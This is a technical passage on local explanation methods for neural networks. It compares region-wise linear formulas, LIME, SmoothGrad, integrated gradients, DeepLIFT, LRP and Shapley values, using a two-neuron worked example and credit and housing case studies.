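No such guarantee exists for the ranking of important features. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for strongly nonlinear models, ranking features by squared slopes can give a very different order from ranking them by their share of the output's variance. For example, 0.01 × sin(200πx) has slopes as steep as 6.3, but its value stays within 0.01 of zero.

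### Reading the signs

Sudjianto and colleagues give three rules for reading a feature's coefficients in a parallel coordinate plot:

- If most are large and have the same sign, the feature is important. If all are positive, the prediction rises with the feature, and if all are negative, it falls.
- If most are large but their signs are mixed, the feature's slope is inconsistent between regions, because of either a curved effect or an interaction.
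- If most are close to zero, the feature is unimportant and the model can do without it.

The coefficients of x2 in the two-neuron example are 0, 1, 1 and 2. These cover all four regions and none is negative, so raising x2 never lowers the output. A plot for a real network usually covers only regions with training data, and often only the largest of those, so the slope could be negative in a region the plot omits.

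The coefficients of x1 are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The rule for mixed signs describes them correctly, since raising x1 increases the output in the top region and decreases it in the bottom one. But their average is zero, so someone who looked only at the average might remove x1 from the model, even though it is involved in a third of the output's variance.

The rule about coefficients close to zero is the riskiest of the three, because it only requires them to be near zero in most regions. In a credit model, for example, a past bankruptcy might matter a great deal, but only for applicants in a few small regions. Most of the coefficients for bankruptcy would be near zero, but removing the feature would still greatly change the predictions for those applicants.

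### Telling a curved effect from an interaction

Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network on simulated data where the output was X1² − 0.5 × X2 plus a little noise. A third feature, X3, had no effect. The network's slopes for X1 averaged about 0, with a standard deviation of about 2. The slopes for X2 were all close to −0.5, and those for X3 were close to 0.

The slopes for x1 in the two-neuron example also average zero but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.71. They vary because the effect of x1 depends on x2, whereas the slopes in the simulated data vary because the effect of X1 is curved. A violin plot would show coefficients on both sides of zero in either case. Kucherenko and Iooss explain that a wide spread of effects can also mean either a curve or an interaction in the Morris method, an older technique that changes one feature at a time by a fixed step.

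PiML's pairwise plot can distinguish a curved effect from an interaction. Each point represents a region, with the coefficient on the vertical axis and the average value of a feature in that region on the horizontal axis. A feature's coefficient changes with its own average if its effect is curved, and with another feature's average if the two interact.

In the table of regions, the x1 coefficients 1 and −1 both occur where x1 averages 0.5, so the value of x1 cannot explain the difference. The coefficients increase linearly with the average of x2, from −1 at 0.17 to 0 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.83. This is an interaction, because the effect of x1 on the output depends on x2. For a curved function such as |x1 − 0.5|, the x1 coefficient would instead be −1 where x1 averages 0.25 and 1 where it averages 0.75.

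In the same plot, the coefficients of x2 range from 0 to 2. They rise steadily with the average of x1 but show no trend against the average of x2, so the range reflects the same interaction between x1 and x2. PiML's guide suggests that a wide range of coefficients may indicate a nonlinear effect, but that is not the cause here.

Pizarroso and colleagues similarly add a point for every case to the violin plot and colour it by the feature's value. For a network that predicts electricity demand in Madrid, the slope for temperature was negative on cold days, when warmer weather reduces heating, and positive on hot days, when it increases air conditioning. The colours separate the negative slopes from the positive ones, which shows that the mixed signs come at least partly from a curved response to temperature.

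Neither method works well when features are strongly correlated. If x1 and x2 nearly always rise together, a coefficient that changes with one will also appear to change with the other. An interaction among three features may not show up in any plot of only two features. A region's average can also poorly represent where the region lies. For instance, the left region of the two-neuron example covers every value of x2 from 0 to 1.

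### Housing prices and credit applications

On the Boston housing data, the sixth and thirteenth features stood out in both the parallel coordinate plot and the joint importance chart. In the standard version of the data, these are the average number of rooms and the percentage of residents classed as "lower status". On the FICO credit data, five of the 35 features stood out in the parallel coordinate plot, and Sudjianto and colleagues found this broadly consistent with the importance chart. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the plot and the chart summarize the same coefficients.

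The housing network had also overfitted. Its mean squared error was 0.0094 on test data, more than four times the 0.0022 on training data. Its formulas reproduce the network exactly, but some of their slopes probably reflect chance patterns in the training sample.

The main warning sign was that many regions had hardly any data. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that contained a single training case or, in classification, cases of only one class. These made up 84.9% of regions for the two circles, 52.9% for the housing data and 98.2% for the FICO data. The table compares these three sets of regions with two smaller ones, from a home-lending network in the same paper and a network in PiML's *Example TaiwanCredit HighCode* that predicts whether credit card clients will default.

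| Data set | Hidden units | Training cases | Regions | Single-case or single-class regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston housing | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home lending | 10 | about 6,570 | 62 | 23% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 80 | 24,000 | 22 | 32% |

The slopes in a single-case region are hard to trust because many formulas with different slopes would give the same prediction for that case. In a single-class region, the slopes can't be checked against differences in outcome because every case has the same outcome. But a network that separates two classes well will naturally have single-class regions far from the boundary, so these regions don't always indicate a problem.

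The parallel coordinate plots for the housing and FICO data omit these regions. For the FICO data, this removes about 7,290 regions and leaves about 130. Each omitted region contains at least one applicant, so the remaining lines can represent at most about 8% of the training cases. The joint importance formula includes every region, so the two FICO plots describe largely different groups of applicants. This is another reason not to give too much weight to their agreement.

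Tiny regions crowd around the centre of the polar plot, where their angles are hard to read. The profile plot avoids them by drawing only the largest regions, but ten of the FICO network's 7,423 regions reveal little about the network as a whole. A violin plot weighted by cases gives each tiny region little weight, but thousands of them together can determine the plot's shape.

The share of regions can also overstate the problem. In the Taiwan example, 7 of the 22 regions have a single case or a single class, but they contain only 19 of the 24,000 clients. The four largest regions contain 98.5% of the clients. This network was trained with a penalty that shrinks its weights, which tends to reduce the number of regions. Ideally, a coefficient plot should report the shares of both regions and cases that it omits.

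### The home-lending network

Sudjianto and colleagues also applied the plots to home loan data, which they had modified for confidentiality. About 1% of the original million records were defaults, so they sampled the records to make half the cases defaults. The network had 55 features and two hidden layers of five units each. It classified 75.8% of the test cases correctly. Of its 62 regions, 14 contained only one case or cases from only one class, and the parallel coordinate plot showed the other 48.

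A regulated lender has to show that each feature affects the prediction in a way that makes business sense. The two most important features here were the borrower's FICO score, a widely used American credit score, and the forecast loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan amount relative to the home's expected value. In the profile plots, a higher FICO score lowered the predicted default risk and a higher loan-to-value ratio raised it, as lenders would expect.

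These plots are more convincing than those for the FICO credit data, because here the largest regions cover most of the borrowers. The largest region contains 2,303 cases, about 35%, and the 16 largest contain about 91%. The profiles still don't cover every region, so a lender that needs to rule out a slope in the wrong direction would need to inspect the coefficient in all 62 formulas, which is easy with so few.

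### Comparing accuracy inside and outside a region

The local accuracy of a region's formula is how well it predicts the training cases in that region, and its global accuracy is how well it predicts all the training cases. If the formula works well locally but badly elsewhere, the network needs different formulas for different regions. If it works well everywhere, one linear model might replace much of the network.

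The housing formulas fit well only within their own regions. The formula for the largest region, which had 20 cases, had a mean squared error of 0.0025 locally and 0.036 globally. For the five largest regions, the global error was between 15 and 73 times the local error.

For classification, Sudjianto and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one class, such as borrowers who default, higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the two circles, the formula from the second-largest region had an AUC of 0.92 locally but 0.50 globally, because a single straight line cannot separate a circle from a ring around it.

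The credit networks showed the opposite pattern. In six of the ten largest FICO regions, the formula performed poorly locally but well globally, which Sudjianto and colleagues call "extraordinary extrapolation strength". In the home-lending network, the global AUC was higher than the local one in each of the 16 largest regions. One region of 155 cases, where 93.5% of borrowers defaulted, had a local AUC of 0.58 and a global AUC of 0.82.

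The gap between local and global AUC reflects the difficulty of the comparisons as well as the quality of the formula, which is a simpler explanation than extraordinary extrapolation. Borrowers in the same region tend to resemble each other, so they are hard to rank. Across the whole data set, many comparisons are between a very safe borrower and a very risky one, and almost any sensible formula gets those right.

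Comparing one formula's global AUC with that of the whole network is more informative. For home lending, the largest region's formula had an AUC of 0.834 on all the training cases, compared with 0.848 for the full network. In PiML's Taiwan example, the figures were 0.728 and 0.743. In both examples, a single linear formula ranked borrowers almost as well as the network did.

Local AUCs are unreliable in small regions. The Taiwan example includes regions of two or three clients with a perfect local AUC of 1, and a region of 11 clients with an AUC of 0.08, far worse than guessing. The AUC is undefined in a region with only one class, because it measures how well the model ranks one class above the other.

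## Fitting a straight line around one input

A region's formula is exact, but the region may contain only one applicant, and computing the formula requires the network's weights. We can instead fit a linear formula to a neighbourhood of the input whose size we choose. We sample points from the neighbourhood, run them through the model, and find the formula with the smallest average squared error. This works for any model we can query, even if its weights are secret. But the slopes are estimates, and they depend on the neighbourhood.

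### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain a model's prediction at x, LIME finds the simple model g that minimises

sum over samples z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², plus a penalty for complexity

Here f(z) is the original model's output for the sample z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A sample at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of a sample at x, and one at distance 2σ gets 2%. The penalty limits g to a fixed number of features, such as ten.

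The simple model takes as input z′, a simplified version of each sample made of on/off features. For text, each feature records whether a word is present. For photographs, each records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. For tables, the standard software divides each column's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data, and the on/off feature records whether the sample falls in the same bin as x.

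Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern in the training data that was unrelated to religion, and this was not apparent from its accuracy.

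The simplified features also limit what LIME can find. For example, if a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", greying out patches will not show that the colour matters.

The samples may also be unrealistic. As *Regional Explanations* points out, LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so it can create a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes alternatives that use real data. DLIME groups the training cases into clusters, while MAPLE and SLISE select neighbouring cases. However, there may be few real cases near an unusual input, and if two features always rise together in those cases, the fit cannot separate their effects.

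### How the width changes LIME's coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated what LIME returns for tabular data when the model being explained is linear, so the correct slopes are known. They left out the complexity penalty and measured distance in the original features. With enough samples, each LIME coefficient is close to the model's slope multiplied by a factor that differs between features. A feature with no effect therefore gets a coefficient near zero.

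The factor is the feature's average value inside the input's bin minus its average outside, both weighted by LIME's weights, so it can be negative. If a higher income always raises a credit score, an applicant in the lowest income bin still gets a negative LIME coefficient for income, because being in that bin lowers the score. LIME's coefficient for a feature in tabular data is therefore closer to a contribution than to a slope.

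The factor can also be zero. LIME's samples cover the whole range of the data, so the weighted samples centre on a point between the input and the data's average. If the kernel width equals the data's standard deviation, this point is halfway between them. When the point falls in the middle of the input's bin, the samples above and below the bin balance out, so the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope.

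Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with ten features and the model 10 × x1 − 10 × x2. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 was zero. It changes sign at that width, so a small change in a software setting can reverse a feature's apparent effect.

They found no principled way to choose the width. If it is very large, one line has to describe the whole model. If it is very small, every sample with any weight falls in the same bins as the input, leaving no differences to fit. LIME's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) describes as too large to be truly local.

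### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps for image networks often look like scattered dots. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that they may do so because the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved gradually from one photograph to a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially.

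Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of the gradients at x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Averaging slopes over this neighbourhood removes rapid fluctuations. For example, the steep slopes of 0.01 × sin(200πx), the function from the previous section, average to almost zero when σ = 0.01.

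Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the best noise level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, so their results show that SmoothGrad's maps look cleaner but not that they are more faithful.

### Why the averaged gradient is a fitted slope

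SmoothGrad averages slopes and never fits a line, yet with Gaussian noise it gives the slopes of the best-fitting line. To see why, consider a single feature. Let a be a noisy copy of x, and let p(a) be the bell curve centred on x. The least-squares slope is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which is σ². The slope of the bell curve itself is

p′(a) = −p(a) × (a − x)/σ²

Integrating by parts then gives

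average of f′(a) = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ f(a) (a − x) p(a) da

The last integral is the covariance of a and f(a), so the average gradient equals the least-squares slope. With several features and independent noise, the same argument works for each feature. This result, known as Stein's lemma, requires a function without jumps, so it applies to ReLU networks but not to decision trees. A tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, while a line fitted to its outputs can still have a nonzero slope.

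In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used the lemma to connect SmoothGrad to C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME fits a line to the original features, using Gaussian samples with equal weights and no complexity penalty. They proved that the two methods give the same coefficients on average, even when the noise is correlated between features. The result does not extend to LIME's standard version for tables, because that version bins continuous features.

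In tests on small networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad settled faster, probably because each gradient provides a slope for every feature, while each C-LIME query provides only one output. C-LIME's advantage is that it doesn't need gradients.

We can calculate the averages exactly for the two-neuron example at (0.9, 0.6). With σ = 0.2 for each feature, the noise in x1 + x2 and in x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. The first unit receives 0.5 before noise and is on in 96.1% of the noisy copies, and the second receives 0.3 and is on in 85.6%. The average slope is therefore 0.961 − 0.856, or about 0.11, for x1 and 0.961 + 0.856, or about 1.82, for x2. The exact slopes at the original point are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.

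| Noise σ | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Line's value at (0.9, 0.6) | Variation in output reproduced | Samples outside the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.200 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.199 | 99.8% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.82 | 0.183 | 97% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.143 | 88% | 63% |

The exact slopes describe how the output responds to slight changes in this input. They hold for any move shorter than 0.21, the distance to the nearest boundary. The averaged slopes define the straight line that best predicts the output for random changes of about 0.2 in each feature. If x1 falls by 0.4, to 0.5, the network's output drops from 0.2 to 0.1. The exact formula still predicts 0.2, while the fitted line predicts 0.14, which is closer. But the fitted line wrongly predicts that a small increase in x1 would raise the output.

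The identity applies only to signed slopes. Smilkov and colleagues plotted absolute values for everyday photographs, because an object such as a ball can be darker or lighter than its background. Taking absolute values before averaging stops opposite slopes from cancelling, so the average no longer describes a fitted line.

Many noisy copies are not valid inputs, as the last column of the table shows. In images, noise can push a pixel below black or above white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, estimates their share at up to 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

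### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all approximate the model near an input with a linear formula, which they call *local function approximation*. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use around the input and in their loss, the measure of error that the fit minimises. The loss compares either the outputs of the model and the formula or their slopes. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over the neighbourhood, fits this framework because a linear formula has the same slopes everywhere, and the best match to a set of varying slopes is their average.

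| Method | Neighbourhood of x | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at a time set to zero | Outputs |
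| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted to give Shapley values | Outputs |

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model's own coefficients when the model is linear. For continuous features, only the three methods that add noise do this. For the credit-score formula, they return the coefficients, 1.5 and −30. The other five return Ana's contributions measured against zero, +150 and −60, so they are unsuitable for estimating slopes. For on/off features, Han and colleagues recommend occlusion, LIME or KernelSHAP, because Gaussian noise would produce meaningless values.

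They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear formula fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear formula can achieve across all inputs. In the two-neuron example, the formula with the smallest worst-case error over the square is x2 − 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at all four corners. The formula 2 × x2 − 1 is exact around (0.9, 0.6), but at (0, 1) it gives 1 when the network outputs 0.

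Using a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. The methods that multiply by the input did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. A test can therefore favour a method simply because the test and the method use the same neighbourhood.

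### Choosing the width

No sampling width suits every purpose, so the width should match the size of the changes the reader cares about. If a lender wants to know how a few thousand dollars of income affects a score, the sampled incomes should differ from the applicant's by a few thousand dollars. Each feature needs its own width unless all features are on a common scale.

The next step is to check the line on new samples from the same neighbourhood. *SymTorch* (2026), for example, uses 500 for each explanation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the samples were drawn and a measure of fit, such as the share of variation the line reproduces. If the fit is poor, one can narrow the neighbourhood or report that no single line describes it. A good fit does not guarantee that every slope is accurate. The line for σ = 0.2 reproduces 97% of the variation mainly because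 x2 has a large effect, so the 97% is weak evidence that the slope for x1 is accurate. Repeating the fit at half and double the width is useful because it shows which slopes change.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a theoretical reason to report more than slopes. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the reader also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small enough. For ReLU networks, the distance to the nearest boundary provides similar information, because it shows how far the slopes apply.

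Some papers choose the width automatically. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), whose method measures contributions, uses the largest noise level that keeps the average output at or above 95% of the original. In the two-neuron example, this rule gives a σ of about 0.17. The rule makes sense for a class probability but not for an output that can be negative. It keeps the output steady but doesn't ensure that a straight line fits.

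*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why SmoothGrad maps of the same image can differ between noise levels. Gradients exaggerate rapid fluctuations in the output, while noise removes the fastest ones, so each noise level shows fluctuations of a particular scale. For maps of squared gradients, the paper proposes either choosing the level that captures the most information about the network or averaging over many levels. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice, but the resulting map no longer describes a single neighbourhood and takes longer to compute.

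*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids repeated sampling by replacing each unit's on/off switch with a gradual one. The two-neuron calculation similarly replaced 1 and 0 with the probability that each unit is on.

Other refinements improve the fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* compares LIME with LEMON, which fits a line to samples drawn directly from the neighbourhood, and with its own HF-LIME, which samples in a similar way but fits curves. On average, LEMON reduced LIME's typical error by 47% and HF-LIME by 65%. A straight line therefore achieved most of the improvement, with the advantage of giving one slope per feature.

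A fitted line also usually misses the prediction it is supposed to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found this consistently with LIME, and their own method forces the formula to match the model at the input. LIME sometimes had a lower average error because it did not have to satisfy this condition, but the new method was better at identifying other inputs for which the model gives a similar output. In the two-neuron example with σ = 0.2, forcing the line through the network's output would raise the line by 0.017 and leave both slopes unchanged, because the noise is centred on the input. Koriche and colleagues use on/off features, which can change in only one direction, so the condition can change their slopes too.

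## Contributions measured against a reference input

For a linear formula, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the reference. A neural network's coefficients can change between the reference and the input, which leaves no single coefficient to multiply by. Several rules exist for this case, and most of them satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the contributions add up to the change in the output:

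sum of contributions = f(x) − f(reference)

Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not each feature's share, because adding any amount to one feature's contribution and subtracting the same amount from another's leaves the sum unchanged.

### Gradient times input

The simplest rule multiplies each feature's value by its coefficient at the input:

contribution of feature i = x_i × (slope of f with respect to x_i at x)

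In a ReLU network, these products are the terms of the local formula, so adding the region's intercept to their sum gives the exact output. At (0.9, 0.6), the formula for the two-neuron example is 2 × x2 − 1. Feature x1 contributes 0, x2 contributes 1.2, and the intercept of −1 brings the total to 0.2.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe gradient times input as implicitly using a reference of all zeros. But the contributions in this example add up to 1.2, while the output is only 0.2 higher than at (0, 0). The totals differ because the local formula would give −1 at (0, 0), where it does not hold and the network's actual output is 0. Gradient times input is complete only when the region's intercept equals the network's output at zero.

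The contributions can also jump where the output is continuous. At (0.75, 0.75), on the second unit's boundary, the formulas for the two sides both give an output of 0.5, but one gives contributions of 0 and 1.5 and the other gives 0.75 and 0.75.

Another problem is saturation, where the output no longer responds to a feature that has already raised it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the rise to x.

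### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which average the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input instead of using only the slope at the end:

contribution of feature i = (x_i − r_i) × average slope of f with respect to x_i between r and x

Here r is the reference. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the contribution of x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

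Completeness follows from the chain rule. As the input moves along the line, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times (x_i − r_i). Integrating this rate from r to x gives f(x) − f(r), and the integral of each feature's term is its contribution.

For a ReLU network, the average slope is the average of the coefficients in the regions the line crosses, weighted by the share of the line in each region. Two thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.6) lies in the bottom region, where the coefficients are (−1, 1), and the rest lies in the right region, where they are (0, 2). The weighted averages are −2/3 and 4/3. Multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.6 gives contributions of −0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 0.2.

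In practice, software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. Comparing the sum of the contributions with the change in output shows whether it used enough points.

Any other path from the reference to the input also gives complete contributions, but usually splits them differently. *Guided* versions adapt the path to the network, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results help a reader who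 already accepts the conditions, but they cannot show that a different split is wrong.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

*DeepLIFT*, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass once the network has processed the reference and the input. For each hidden unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and uses this ratio in place of the slope during backpropagation. In the two-neuron example with reference (0, 0), the first unit's input rises from −1 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so the ratio is 1/3. The second unit's ratio is 1. The contributions are 0.9 × (1/3 − 1) = −0.6 and 0.6 × (1/3 + 1) = 0.8.

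These are the same as integrated gradients, as they must be for any network with one hidden layer. In such a network, each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the ratio equals the unit's average slope. In deeper networks, a later unit's input may not change at a constant rate, so the two methods can differ. DeepLIFT can also give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a serious flaw. Ancona and colleagues advise against its standard version for networks that multiply units together, where it can lose completeness.

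*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to how much each one added to the unit's total. In the two-neuron example, the output of 0.2 splits into 0.5 for the first unit and −0.3 for the second. The first unit passes 0.9 to x1, 0.6 to x2 and −1 to its constant, and the second passes −0.9 to x1 and 0.6 to x2. The totals are 0 for x1 and 1.2 for x2.

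Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with this basic rule always equals gradient times input when every activation function is a ReLU. Sarpong and Commey restrict the result to networks without bias terms, but the proof doesn't need this restriction because the rule assigns each bias term its share of the relevance. The basic rule fails with sigmoid units because it multiplies by a unit's output divided by its input, which can be very large when the input is near zero. For example, a sigmoid that receives 0.01 outputs about 0.5, a ratio of about 50.

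### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a prediction, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every order in which they could be added. With d features, this gives

contribution of feature i = sum over sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

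where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is their number. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

In the two-neuron example, an absent feature takes the value 0. If x1 is added first, the output falls from 0 to −0.9, and adding x2 then raises it by 1.1 to 0.2. If x2 is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding x1 then raises it by 0.2. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives (−0.9 + 0.2)/2 = −0.35 for x1 and (1.1 + 0)/2 = 0.55 for x2.

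Integrated gradients change both features together, while Shapley values change them one at a time and so use inputs such as (0.9, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function min(x1, x2), using the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values assign half to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

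An exact calculation needs the output for every set of features. For the 35 features of the FICO credit network, that is about 34 billion sets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced *SHAP*, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, resembles LIME in fitting a linear formula to features that are present or absent, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Each set of s features out of d gets the weight

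(d − 1)/(C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

With ten features, a set of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the contributions to be complete. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the sets, so its results vary from run to run. Faster versions exist for particular models. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and TreeSHAP handles decision trees.

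Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The first is that the contributions add up to the prediction, and the second is that absent features get zero. The third is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its contribution does not fall. The proof assumes that v(S) is already defined, so it does not determine what the output should be when a feature is absent.

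### Filling in absent features

A network needs a value for every feature, so an absent feature must still be given one. This can be the value from a single reference, as in the calculation above. Another option is to insert values from many cases in the data and average the outputs, which gives *marginal* (or interventional) Shapley values. *Conditional* Shapley values average only over cases that match the input on the features that are present.

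Suppose Ana's file in the credit-score example lists her income a second time, in euros, and the formula ignores that entry. Suppose also that income is unrelated to missed payments. Measured against the average applicant, the marginal method gives her dollar income +60, as before, and her euro income 0. The conditional method gives each +30, because knowing the euro figure reveals the dollar figure, and whichever figure comes first gets the credit.

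*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. Marginal values are the better default for showing what a network computes, since they assign zero to any feature the network ignores. However, they depend on the network's output for impossible combinations of inputs, such as one applicant's income in dollars with another's in euros. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because marginal values rely on these unrealistic inputs.

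Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP" whether conditional or marginal averages were used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but their general-purpose estimates assume independent features and are therefore marginal. One version of TreeSHAP estimates neither. Filom and colleagues built two decision trees that compute the same function and found that this version ranked the features differently for each tree.

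### Five answers for one prediction

The table lists the results at (0.9, 0.6), where the output is 0.2. The last row uses marginal Shapley values averaged over the whole square. The output is 0 at (0, 0), at (0.5, 0.5) and on average, so the contributions in each of the last four rows sum to 0.2.

| Method | Reference | x1 | x2 | What the contributions describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None | 0 | 1.2 | The terms of the local formula, apart from its intercept of −1 |
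| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | −0.6 | 0.8 | Raising both features from zero together |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | −0.35 | 0.55 | Raising one feature from zero and then the other, averaged over both orders |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 | Moving straight from the centre of the square |
| Shapley values | Average over the square | 0.05 | 0.15 | The difference from the average output |

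The contribution of x1 is negative, zero or positive depending on the row, and all five rows are correct. The line from (0, 0) passes through the bottom region, where raising x1 lowers the output. The line from (0.5, 0.5) stays in the right region, where x1 has no effect. The last row is the right one for explaining why this output differs from a typical one. If (0, 0) is a meaningful starting point, such as two machines switched off, the second row describes turning them up together and the third, one at a time.

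### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences they used the typical frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the contributions over the copies. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose score is near zero, so that the contributions add up to approximately the input's score.

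A black reference is less suitable for photographs. Integrated gradients multiply by each pixel's difference from the reference, so a black pixel always gets a contribution of zero, even if the network recognises a cat by its black fur. A grey reference has the same problem with grey pixels. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from an all-zero reference to the data's average could reverse the sign of most contributions.

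*Expected gradients* average integrated gradients over many references drawn from the data, so the result doesn't depend on one reference colour. Deep SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, the contributions then add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Comparing with the average is a sensible default for tabular data, but comparing with a narrower group is often more informative. For example, an applicant refused a loan may learn more from a comparison with approved applicants than from one with all applicants.

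### The scatter plot of contributions

To see how a feature's contribution varies across the data rather than in one prediction, we can calculate it for many cases and plot one point per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced this plot for Shapley values as the SHAP dependence plot.

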